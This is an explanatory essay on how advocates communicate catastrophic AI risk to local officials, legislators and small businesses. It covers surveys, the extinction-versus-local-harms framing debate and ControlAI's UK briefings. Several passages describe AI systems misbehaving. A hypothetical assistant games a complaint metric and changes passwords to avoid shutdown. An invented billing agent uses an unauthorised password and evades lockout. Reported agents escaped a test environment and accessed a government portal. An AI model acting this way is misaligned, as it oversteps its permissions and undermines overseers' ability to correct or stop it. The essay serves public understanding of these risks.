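# Communicating catastrophic AI risk to local officials and small businesses

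## What local officials and small firms know about AI, and what they are being told

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death, social collapse or, in the extreme case, human extinction. People who warn of it have mostly addressed national governments and the few companies that build the most capable systems. In 2026 the warning also reached county, municipal and township officials, state and devolved legislators, and small-business owners. Councils in New York and Bloomington were among those that heard it.

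Few local officials or small business owners are AI specialists, and most have little power over AI developers. Advocates disagree about how to speak to them. Some would state the extinction risk outright. Others would start with local harms, tell a story, or explain step by step how a failure could happen. Some critics think councils and small firms should not hear about extinction at all.

### Alignment failure and loss of control

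The warning rests on two ideas. Alignment failure means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

A bookshop owner might set up an AI assistant to answer customers' emails and judge it by the number of complaints still open at the end of the day. If the assistant closes the complaints without answering them, the count falls to zero and the customers are as angry as before. This is an alignment failure, because the assistant did well on the owner's measure without doing what the owner meant by it. Nobody hacked the system and no part of it broke. The owner can end the failure in a minute by changing the instructions.

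Suppose the assistant also manages the shop's passwords, and changes them to avoid being switched off because that would leave complaints open. The owner has then lost control of it too, though a call to the supplier would probably still fix the problem. The argument about catastrophic risk concerns systems that such a call could not fix, above all superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks and could therefore foresee and block its makers' attempts to stop it. Specialists disagree about whether assistants like the bookshop's will lead to such systems.

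Catastrophic AI risk is hard to convey to a council. A flood officer can point to the last flood, but no AI system has caused mass death, so a speaker has to argue from much smaller failures and from reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. There is also no agreed probability to cite. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, note that in the largest survey of AI researchers, respondents gave non-negligible probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so sceptics and alarmed councillors can both cite the result. The risk also stems from training and release decisions at a handful of companies, in which a township supervisor has no part.

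### What each audience can decide

Local officials in the United States buy software, write rules for their own staff, pass ordinances on matters such as land use, and adopt resolutions, which formally state a council's view and usually carry no legal force. Their greatest power over the AI industry is arguably their control of land use. Walton (2026), in *AI is creeping into WNC governments*, reported that Asheville, North Carolina, has a policy on how its staff may use AI and that its council imposed a one-year moratorium on data centres.

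Even this power is uneven, because a township may have the legal authority to decide on a data centre but lack the staff to negotiate over it. Stephanie Leiser directs the University of Michigan centre that regularly surveys the state's 1,856 local governments. In Michigan Public's *Most elected officials skeptical of new data center proposals, per UM survey* (2026), she compared a small township facing a data-centre company to David facing Goliath. She also reported more opposition than support for new data centres among local officials, with the strongest opposition in rural places.

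No council can set the conditions under which a company trains a model, or order a company to withdraw one from use. It can press a higher government to do so, and that sometimes has an effect. Hatz and colleagues cite AI guidelines from the city of Seattle that influenced Washington state law.

US state legislators hold more of the relevant power. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Congress had stalled on AI regulation while states went ahead, six months after President Trump warned them not to. State bills covered chatbots and children, employers' use of AI, and steps developers must take to try to prevent a catastrophe, although lawmakers had retreated from earlier, broader attempts. Members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have narrower powers. They can question ministers and legislate on public services such as health and education, but the UK Parliament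 retains control of national security and most product regulation.

The owner of a small firm decides which tools to buy and which accounts and data those tools can access. The owner can also change suppliers or complain through a trade association, but a five-person firm will rarely get a large AI company to change a contract, let alone a model.

Guidance for local officials and small firms from their own associations treats AI as a tool to adopt with care, and most of what these audiences hear about AI has nothing to do with extinction. The National League of Cities' *Creating AI Policy or Guidelines in Your City* (2026), from an association of US municipalities, introduces AI as a way to support services, improve operations and engage residents. In England, the Local Government Association, which represents councils, lists a playbook for "agentic AI" dated October 2026 on its *Artificial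 intelligence* page. An AI agent carries out tasks in other software by itself instead of only answering questions. A councillor may therefore receive advice on deploying AI agents in the same month as a warning that the agents could escape human control.

### What officials think, and how well informed they feel

The best evidence on local officials is now three years old. Hatz and colleagues commissioned CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys US officials, to draw random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The first wave, in April and May 2022, had 524 complete responses, and the second, in May and June 2023, had 504. ChatGPT was released between the two waves. The samples were independent, so the results compare two groups of officials rather than track the same people over time.

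Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in the first wave to 74% in the second, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The overall rise is statistically significant. The extra rise among Republicans is not among the regression's significant results, so the evidence that the party gap narrowed is weaker. The researchers say they cannot rule out causes other than ChatGPT.

The other headline figures pool both waves. Across the two years, 64% of officials supported regulation, though support was higher by mid-2023. Just over half (54%) said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI (an earlier draft of the paper had 52%). When asked whether their local government would have to make AI-related decisions in the next few years, 57% thought it unlikely and 34% thought it likely.

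In the pooled answers on AI's effects up to 2050, 83% of officials expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 64% weaker data security. A smaller majority (56%) expected a higher probability of war between great powers, although about a quarter chose "I don't know" on that item. Officials also expected more innovation (62%). The list of seventeen possible effects did not include loss of control or extinction, so the study does not show whether local officials had ever considered either.

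Surveys from 2025 and 2026 are smaller or more local and mostly concern the use of AI, but they suggest that the majority who expected no AI decisions were wrong. WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026) describes a survey of Wisconsin city and village leaders in which 49% used AI occasionally and 16% frequently, mainly for drafting and other office work. The places with occasional or frequent users had an average population of 7,403, compared with 2,279 for the rest. Of the English councils that answered the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), 95% were using or exploring AI, and 68% of those were paying outside suppliers for it or in the process of buying. Only a third of councils replied, and those keen on AI may have been more likely to respond.

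*AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) surveyed 35 people, mostly senior staff of small Pennsylvania townships and boroughs. Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least monthly and more than a quarter used free personal accounts for it, yet most had no policy on such tools. Half named lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible adoption. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but researchers seldom reach governments this small, and nearly 90% of Pennsylvania's 2,555 municipalities have fewer than 10,000 residents. Respondents wanted to see what neighbouring governments were doing and ranked a formal report or written guidance well below that, so a briefing paper may not be the best way to inform them about AI risk.

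The English councils describe a similar gap. Among those buying from suppliers, 61% said that understanding how AI is embedded in a product was a great or moderate barrier, and a council can hardly restrain a system it does not know it has. *Report finds uneven AI readiness across councils* (Eichler, 2026) summarises a Heriot-Watt University study of 208 UK councils, in which some had built strong data foundations, many were still at the earliest stage, and Scottish councils benefited from national programmes.

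Officials mostly name familiar risks. English councils put cyber security first (83% rated it a great or moderate risk), then deepfakes and disinformation (69%), then reputation and residents' trust (68%). The Pennsylvania staff wrote about privacy, bias, legal exposure and the loss of human connection. *What Municipalities Really Want*, by Croce and Siddiki, found that 52 municipal leaders in New York State were moderately comfortable with AI that provides information and much less comfortable with AI in democratic processes. That last finding is the closest to a concern about losing control of AI, but discomfort with AI in democratic processes is very different from fear of an AI that nobody can switch off.

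State legislators' views are less settled. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports an anonymous March poll of the Ohio General Assembly. Most respondents used AI in their work, 38% were undecided about more AI in government, and only 3% thought that people should avoid it. Democrats preferred federal to state regulation by 73% to 7%, while Republicans preferred state regulation by 40% to 28%. Forty members replied, and the percentages suggest that 15 were Democrats and 25 Republicans, so a single Democrat shifts the party's figure by almost seven points. Still, the split is a problem for anyone who asks a state legislature to act, because legislators who favour regulation may think the federal government should do it.

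### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

When advocates claim that a way of speaking about AI risk "works", they may mean any of five things.

| Outcome | Meaning | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The listener notices the message and takes it in | Opening the email, coming to the hearing, recalling the message a week later |
| Understanding | The listener can explain the risk correctly | Telling an alignment failure apart from a hack or a software bug |
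| Concern | The listener thinks the risk serious | A higher rating of its likelihood or severity |
| Support for a policy | The listener favours a particular measure | Agreement that developers should have safety duties |
| Action | The listener does something that costs time, money or political capital | A vote, a contract clause, a permission withdrawn from an AI tool |

The surveys give reason to doubt that each step in the table leads to the next. Between 2022 and 2023, support for regulation among local officials rose by 18 points, yet Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in any of the harms and benefits that officials expected from AI. Those expectations are the nearest thing to a measure of concern in their data. Officials may have come to see the same harms as closer, or as more properly the business of government, but we can't tell which from the data.

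Officials who are concerned about AI can also fail to support specific measures. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of 129 state legislative offices in 44 states, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022. About 96% supported the careful management of AI. Given two statements, 73% chose the one calling AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over the one stressing the benefits of innovation, and 65% thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait. But only 45% said they would support a law requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products. Differences in the form of the questions account for some of the drop, and because the response rate was about 2%, the sample probably over-represents legislators interested in AI. Party mattered more for firmer measures, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans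 favouring formal government regulation over lighter oversight.

Support does not always lead to action. More than half of the Pennsylvania staff without an AI policy said that one would be valuable. Around two-fifths of all respondents described their leaders' position on AI as neutral or unclear. A speaker could persuade everyone in such an office and still change nothing, because nobody there has time to write the policy.

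Of the five outcomes, understanding is the one advocates most often mistake for agreement. A councillor may understand the argument about loss of control and still reject it because the systems seem too speculative or other risks deserve the money more. Another may be badly frightened but misunderstand the danger as a robot uprising. People can also act with neither understanding nor concern, as when a shop owner restricts an AI tool's permissions because an insurer requires it. An experiment that measures one outcome is therefore weak evidence about the others, and action is the hardest of the five to measure.

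### One risk in four versions

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, such as extinction, jobs, children or local services. Jacobson and colleagues describe a case in which the choice of frame mattered. In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that such tools let in racial bias, but some members denied that the bias existed and resisted the bill. The sponsor then put transparency first, complaining that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. The sponsor's side had also made the bill milder by dropping a requirement that the tools be free of bias, so the new frame was not the only reason it passed.

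In this invented example, the town of Alder Creek uses an AI agent to process overdue water bills. The agent is allowed to draft shut-off notices, but only the clerk is allowed to order a shut-off. The risk is that the agent finds an administrator's password in an old email and orders the shut-offs itself. Four speakers could each explain this risk to the council differently.

An extinction message is one in which the speaker says outright that AI could end humanity:

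> AI companies are racing to build systems that far exceed human ability, and they do not know how to make such systems do what people intend. Our billing agent could use a password nobody gave it to finish its task. A superintelligence with the same fault could be impossible to stop and could kill everyone on Earth.

With a local-consequence message, the speaker describes what an AI failure would do to a named town, service or firm:

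> The agent that handles our water bills could find an administrator's password and shut off water to 300 homes and the clinic on Mill Street overnight. The clerk's office has two employees, and neither works weekends. Those homes would have no water until one of the employees locked the agent out, and the town would be liable.

A narrative has characters, events and an outcome:

> On Friday evening Dana Ruiz, the town clerk, left the agent to work through the overdue accounts. By Saturday morning 300 homes had no water. She revoked the agent's access and restored the supply. At noon the taps went dry again, because the agent had opened a second account during the night. A contractor disconnected the server on Sunday.

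Expert information consists of facts, figures or judgements on the authority of specialists:

An AI agent with a goal and broad access may take steps its users did not authorise. Security specialists advise giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, logging what it does, and having a way to shut it off that does not depend on the agent. They disagree about how likely a far more capable system would be to escape control altogether.

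Suppose each speaker ends with the same two requests: that a staff member approve every shut-off, and that the council urge the state legislature to place safety duties on AI developers.

The versions differ in both frame and form. The frame is what the message puts first, either extinction or local consequences. The form is either narrative or expert information, and either form can carry either frame. Dana Ruiz's weekend is a story about local consequences, but a story could also be about the end of the world, and a panel of scientists could sign a one-sentence warning of extinction. If the third message did better than the first in a test, the reason might be the story, the water, or the clerk's name. The narrative also contains a small loss of control, the second account, which the local-consequence message lacks.

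The two requests also depend on different beliefs. Alder Creek can adopt the approval rule on its own authority, and any one of the four speakers gives it enough reason to. A council could hear about the 300 homes and vote for the rule without having any opinion about extinction. The case for appealing to the state legislature rests partly on a claim about systems far stronger than a billing agent. The first speaker asserts this claim, the fourth reports that it is disputed, and the other two never mention it.

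## The case for stating the extinction risk directly

The first speaker at Alder Creek told the council that a superintelligence could kill everyone on Earth. Advocates of this approach are blunt because a listener's idea of the danger determines which remedies seem sensible. A council that has heard only about the billing agent will require a clerk to approve every shut-off. That rule is good for a billing agent but does nothing about a system that a company in another state is training to outperform people at nearly everything. On this view, officials cannot act on a danger nobody has told them about, and a softened warning leads them to work on the wrong problem.

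The head of CeSIA, a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI safety, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that most decision-makers are already occupied with bias and deepfakes. The essay partly blames advocates. Around ten civil-society groups, most of which had publicly called for "red lines" on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation but named no specific risk in it, fearing that officials who disputed the risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks.

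CeSIA also searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. The count shows how rarely organisations raise the subject, but not why. Many may have left it out because they don't believe in the risk, rather than to soften their message.

CeSIA's head allows one exception, saying it can make sense to be less blunt in a first meeting if the proposed measure does not depend on understanding catastrophic risk. This exception fits Alder Creek's approval rule better than the town's appeal to the state legislature.

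### How ControlAI briefs a legislator

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, used the direct approach in meetings with more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez (2025) describes the meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Just over a third of the parliamentarians were MPs, a similar share were members of the House of Lords, and just under a third came from the Scottish Parliament, the Senedd in Wales and the Northern Ireland Assembly. These devolved members usually have two to four staff, few of whom know much about AI, and in that respect they resemble local officials.

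ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for politicians with a known interest in AI but found this slow, so she began writing to people she had no connection with. When they did not reply, she wrote again, because busy politicians tend to answer whatever is at the top of their inbox. She reports that nobody was angry about this and some thanked her. She offered a 45-minute briefing, usually given by two people, and tried to end each one by asking which colleague might also be interested. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT.

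In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. García Martínez begins her case by showing the politician the list of signatories. She explains that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists whose research underlies modern AI, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Then she waits while the politician reads the names.

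She does this before making any argument because a bare claim that AI could cause extinction invites the reply "How so?", and she does not think an adviser at a campaign group has the standing to answer convincingly. Once the politician has read the list, the claim no longer rests on her authority, and the politician is more likely to wonder what worries the people who build the technology. She can then offer to explain. The speaker at Alder Creek skipped this step and asserted the danger on his own authority.

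García Martínez also compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, drug companies must complete staged trials before they sell a medicine, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. If AI is comparably dangerous, its developers should also have to demonstrate safety first. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to argue either that standards in other industries are too strict or that AI is different.

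Engineers know what load a bridge must bear, but specialists have no agreed test for whether a superintelligence is safe, so a duty to prove safety might amount to a ban. ControlAI would welcome that result, but a legislator who thinks of the duty as an ordinary product standard may not expect it. The comparison with bridges also works without any mention of extinction, because someone who thinks AI is only as dangerous as a badly built bridge has reason enough to support the duty.

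García Martínez avoids terms such as "AGI" and "frontier systems" when she explains the technology, and she assumes no prior knowledge. She often says that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, whereas an AI model learns from large amounts of data, and its developers cannot inspect it to see why it behaves as it does. She wants lines that politicians can repeat, because a supporter who cannot explain a position to constituents will be reluctant to speak about it.

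The objections she met were often basic. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. She suggests responding to this by asking whether boards always prevent harm. Other listeners thought an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its makers. She answers that it only has to work out that a strategy its developer didn't intend would serve its own goals better, which is an alignment failure in a capable system.

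Saying that AI is "grown" explains why developers might miss a fault, but not why the fault would lead to human extinction rather than a lawsuit. ControlAI partly fills this gap with experiments in which AI models have schemed against their developers, but its case still relies heavily on the names on the list.

The meeting ends with one clear request, to support the campaign's statement in public. In her 2026 sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recounts how a parliamentarian stopped her halfway through an explanation to ask what they could do about the problem. After that, she learned to prepare for the request earlier in the conversation. A township supervisor has fewer options than a member of a national parliament, so they are likely to ask the same thing sooner.

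### The hype objection

Some parliamentarians reply that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. This suspicion has persisted since the early briefings. When UK legislators proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems in 2026, TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* treated the proposals as a sign that OpenAI chief Sam Altman's "fear-based marketing" had backfired.

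ControlAI answers that the warnings also come from people without that incentive. Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, Bengio has raised them too, and some company employees have been willing to give up valuable shares to speak publicly. This is a good answer to the charge of salesmanship, but it does not settle whether the warnings are correct, because other prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, reject them. A politician who sees only the list of signatories will not learn about that disagreement.

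According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the Labour MP Darren Jones took a different line, arguing that governments must step in whether or not the warnings are genuine. His position avoids an argument about motives but leaves open what governments should do. They might be justified in halting some research if the warnings are true, but might need rules against misleading investors if they are false.

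The 2023 statement also supports less than ControlAI asks for. It gives no probability or date, and it recommends no policy beyond making the risk a priority. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026), ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, cites the company heads' warnings as grounds for a worldwide ban. Miotti then dismisses the call by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to "pace" AI development, because slowing down would do nothing about extinction. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei are on the list that ControlAI shows to politicians, so a legislator may fairly ask why the campaign relies on their warnings but rejects their proposed response.

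### How much the signatures prove

By mid-May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met, or roughly 24 people, had publicly backed the campaign. Staff and MPs who saw the text at the start had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Their mistake is a warning against softening a message on the advice of a few insiders.

By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 22% of them to members of devolved legislatures, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. A later assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counts 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 in Westminster and 32 in devolved legislatures. A member of the volunteer network Torchbearer Community who posts as lgonza co-wrote it.

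The assessment also gives a higher success rate, about 48.5%. This rate counts only politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, and it excludes anyone who signed without a meeting, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of one in three. Later briefings may have been easier because colleagues had already signed. Politicians briefed in early 2025 had also had another year to decide.

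Not every signature came from a briefing. If some 160 meetings had each involved one undecided politician, a rate of 48.5% would yield about 78 signatures, leaving about 47 unexplained. lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures directly to emails from constituents. García Martínez writes that after the first 40 or 50 supporters, the campaign began to spread from one parliamentarian to another. Some of the later signatures may therefore reflect colleagues' influence more than the message.

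A legislator could sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* while thinking extinction very unlikely. Its first sentence only reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the extinction risk a global priority. The statement then welcomes specialised AI, warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ends by asking the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

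ControlAI was blunt about the danger but introduced its proposed remedy gradually. The statement asks for regulation, and García Martínez says the group argued more directly for prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. That may be sensible campaigning, but it means the early signatures show support for a milder policy than the one ControlAI now seeks.

These figures do not come from an experiment. ControlAI did not randomly assign politicians to hear either an extinction message or a local-consequence message, as researchers have done with the public, and it had no control group. Each politician received the signatories' names, the comparison with other industries, an explanation and a personal visit, often with press cuttings and opinion polls. Any of these could have produced the signature. Two well-prepared visitors might have done just as well with a 45-minute conversation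 about a local consequence such as water bills.

The politicians who took part had also agreed to a meeting. García Martínez does not say how many she approached. If she had emailed 300 and 70 had accepted, 24 supporters would be a third of those briefed but only 8% of those approached. The politicians who refused may have been busy or may have found the subject absurd, and the reason matters a great deal to anyone planning to write to every councillor in a county.

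ControlAI reports its own results, and the outside assessment is not independent of it. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community, the assessment uses ControlAI's data, and ControlAI could comment on the draft. The assessment discloses all this. It compares ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns and finds that only two matched its rate of about 94 parliamentarians a year. The ranking is only a rough guide because the campaigns asked for very different things, from a voter's pledge to support for a particular bill. The count of names is easier to trust because outsiders can check public signatures.

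### From signatures to legislation

Supporters have taken other steps besides signing. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Lord Hunt argued under his own name for an international agreement in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to ban superintelligence in the UK.

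Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support the bill, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. This request was stronger than the original statement but still attracted many names. The government declined. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members without government backing very rarely become law. The Commons is due to debate Sobel's bill at its second reading on 13 November. According to Mondaq, the government has also rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch". By autumn 2026, the campaign had won public support and time in Parliament but had not changed the law.

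The summer's events may explain part of the September support. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company, and according to Mondaq, this and similar incidents caught lawmakers' attention. But ControlAI had already collected 125 signatures by May, before the summer's events.

When legislators put the argument in their own words, they often focused on national security. Sobel told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent AI under human control, and called such a system "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". His bill defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to the security of the United Kingdom. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, spoke of an existential threat to humanity when interviewed for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). But her definition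 of success included heavy investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, which the campaign's statement does not mention. Both legislators can repeat the warning, so it passed ControlAI's test of being memorable. They have also adapted it, and the record does not show whether extinction or security did more to persuade their colleagues.

### Whether volume matters more than framing

An adviser who briefs ministerial aides and senior civil servants in Europe thinks the argument about framing is secondary. He roughly estimates that 2% of the policymakers he deals with know enough about catastrophic AI risk to have an opinion. Another 10% or so have heard about it mainly from people who dismiss it, and the remaining 88% have never discussed it. If he is right, too few people are briefing policymakers, and more meetings would help much more than a better message.

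The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose 100 of a state's 1,000 local officials receive a briefing and a third sign a statement. A much better message that won over half would add about 17 names, while briefing another 100 officials with the old message would add about 33. This assumes that the second hundred are as receptive as the first, but the most interested officials probably accept a meeting first. It also treats the number of officials reached and the framing of the message as separate, but the wording of an email affects whether anyone replies, and officials can repeat a memorable line to colleagues the advocate never meets.

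Industry reaches officials more often than its critics do. lgonza and the co-author found records of 530 meetings on AI between UK ministers and the industry or its allies over fifteen months. At the UK's technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, counted 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry. These figures cover ministers and commissioners, so they are weak evidence of how often a county official hears from either side.

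CeSIA's head adds that high-volume outreach has to include repeating the message to the same officials. The essay cites a study by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which ten minutes of careful doorstep conversation moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small shift. It concludes that a half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing by itself, and that officials take up an issue after hearing about it from several independent people.

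ControlAI's one-in-three figure does not contradict the earlier claim, because the two concern different outcomes. A politician can sign a statement after one meeting because the list of names is impressive and the request is modest, without changing their beliefs much. ControlAI recorded who signed but did not publish a test of what the signatories understood, or of whether they were more worried six months later. Its account also includes repeated emails, follow-up meetings and pressure from constituents, so its successes rarely came from a 45-minute meeting alone. A resident who gets a few minutes to speak at a council meeting has far less opportunity to persuade.

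## The case for starting with harms close to home

Some advocates would leave extinction out if they had only a few minutes to speak. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should begin with harms people already recognise, such as lost jobs and dangers to children. They hope that public pressure over those harms will produce rules that also cover catastrophic risk. They take the extinction risk seriously, so their dispute with groups such as ControlAI is about tactics.

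Trippenbach and Scala's argument is about the public, but it is relevant to officials because politicians respond to issues that voters rank high. When voters rank an issue low, lobbyists and insiders tend to settle it. In June 2025 their employer, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

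When pollsters ask directly, many people say they worry about AI. In the Seismic survey, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. But various polls also find that around 60% are concerned about loss of control, so these figures are no reason to choose jobs over loss of control as a subject. Trippenbach and colleagues instead base their case on a test of 18 messages, in which existential risk came last, and on four ideas from psychology.

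### Why an extinction message might fail

According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of their own death defend themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and existing beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a warning that AI could kill everyone may catch people's attention, but that most will then dismiss it.

The evidence for terror management theory is weaker than it once looked. In a typical experiment, participants write about their own death and then judge an author who praises or criticises their country. *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory* (Burke, Martens and Faucher, 2010) pooled 277 experiments and found a moderate effect. *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022) repeated one well-known experiment in 21 laboratories and found no effect among some 2,200 participants. Defenders replied that several laboratories had tested too few people. Even if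 the effect is real, people's dislike of a critic of their country is weak evidence that they would ignore a warning about AI.

By contrast, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015), which combined results from more than 27,000 participants, found that frightening messages in general, many of them about health, usually shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. The messages worked better when they also told people what to do. A councillor who hears about superintelligence but gets no request has no clear way to act on the fear, unlike a smoker, who can stop smoking.

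A simpler explanation for the public's inaction is that people may not believe the warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which both experts and the public consider an AI catastrophe unlikely, and people who don't believe a warning have no need to repress it. Whether listeners doubt a warning or repress it matters to a speaker, because a clear explanation might persuade a sceptic but would do little for someone who cannot bear the subject.

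Psychologists have firmer evidence that people underestimate exponential growth, which Wagenaar and Sagaria demonstrated in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). A quantity that doubles every month reaches 4,096 times its original size after a year, but someone who assumes it grows by the same amount each month as it did in the first expects it to reach only 13 times. Trippenbach and colleagues think this error makes scenarios of rapidly self-improving AI feel unrealistic.

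People can partly unlearn the error, however. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increased support for social distancing, so a speaker could explain the growth instead of avoiding the subject. The bias also matters only if AI abilities are growing exponentially, and it would weaken a warning about jobs too if the job losses depended on rapid progress.

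The self-reference effect is the finding that people remember a word such as "patient" better after deciding whether it describes them than after considering it in some other way. Symons and Johnson (1997) confirmed the effect across 129 studies in *The Self-Reference Effect in Memory*. Trippenbach and colleagues stretch it from memory to engagement, arguing that because nobody has lived through an AI takeover, listeners have no experience of their own to connect with the warning.

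They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with raising public concern, though it is an awkward counterexample to their argument. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, a remote danger can move people who already have some image of it, and real AI incidents might eventually provide that image.

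The fourth idea is the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they tend to overestimate deaths from tornadoes and underestimate deaths from diabetes. Trippenbach and colleagues illustrate the heuristic with Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare even after the 2023 statement that ControlAI shows to politicians. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news of a 16-year-old's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

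Search figures are volatile, as the researchers acknowledge, and these followed heavy news coverage of a real death. They do not show how people would respond if a campaigner raised the same harm at a meeting. Officials also have a particular reason to be wary of judging risks by vivid cases. Such cases can make a harm seem more common than it is, and a council that spends its money on the most vivid risks may neglect larger ones.

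All four ideas have some support outside AI, though the evidence on reminders of death is disputed. None has direct experimental support as an explanation of how people respond to AI warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their use of the psychology "inferential". Their message test can't provide that support, because extinction could have come last for any of these reasons or because respondents didn't believe it.

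### Turning a remote risk into a local one

To describe an AI failure in local terms, a speaker has to say which service fails, who is affected, for how long, at what cost, and who must respond. The same questions can structure exercises for town officials. Two cases from 2026 provide examples.

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages the government later released.

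The other case is a forecast from May, the New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (2026), which sets out five ways AI could affect the city's jobs and taxes. It gives the harshest, "AI Shockwave", a 5% probability.

| Question | Medicare portal | "AI Shockwave" in New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Which service? | A government statistics portal | Schools, sanitation, public health and other services that depend on taxes |
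| Who is affected? | Agency staff; OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records | People in the 110,000 or more private-sector jobs that the city loses in 2027 |
| For how long? | 83 days from the breach to OpenAI's first email, then five days to confirm the fault | Tax revenue stays below the main forecast until at least mid-2030 |
| At what cost? | Staff time, a taskforce and a government review | About $14 billion in tax revenue |
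| Who must respond? | The agency that runs Medicare, then national security officials and the prime minister's office | The city government, with $7.2 billion in its main reserves |

For a town clerk, the most useful part of the Medicare case may be OpenAI's email to the agency, Services Australia. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not send the email until 10 September. It used an address for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. Word reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

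Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre. Nobody works weekends in the Alder Creek clerk's office, so a speaker there could ask who would read such an email on a Saturday and who has the authority to take the billing system offline. The council could settle both questions that evening.

Judged only by its consequences, however, this incident was minor. Cyprus Mail lists it beside ordinary data breaches, including one that exposed the personal and health information of around 9.7 million customers of the insurer Medibank. A councillor who compared the two might reasonably decide to worry about human hackers rather than AI.

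The Medicare case differed from others because nobody had asked the agent to break in. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", which is close to the definition of an alignment failure. A speaker who omits this to keep the story local loses the only part that bears on catastrophic risk. A speaker can explain it in one sentence, without technical detail.

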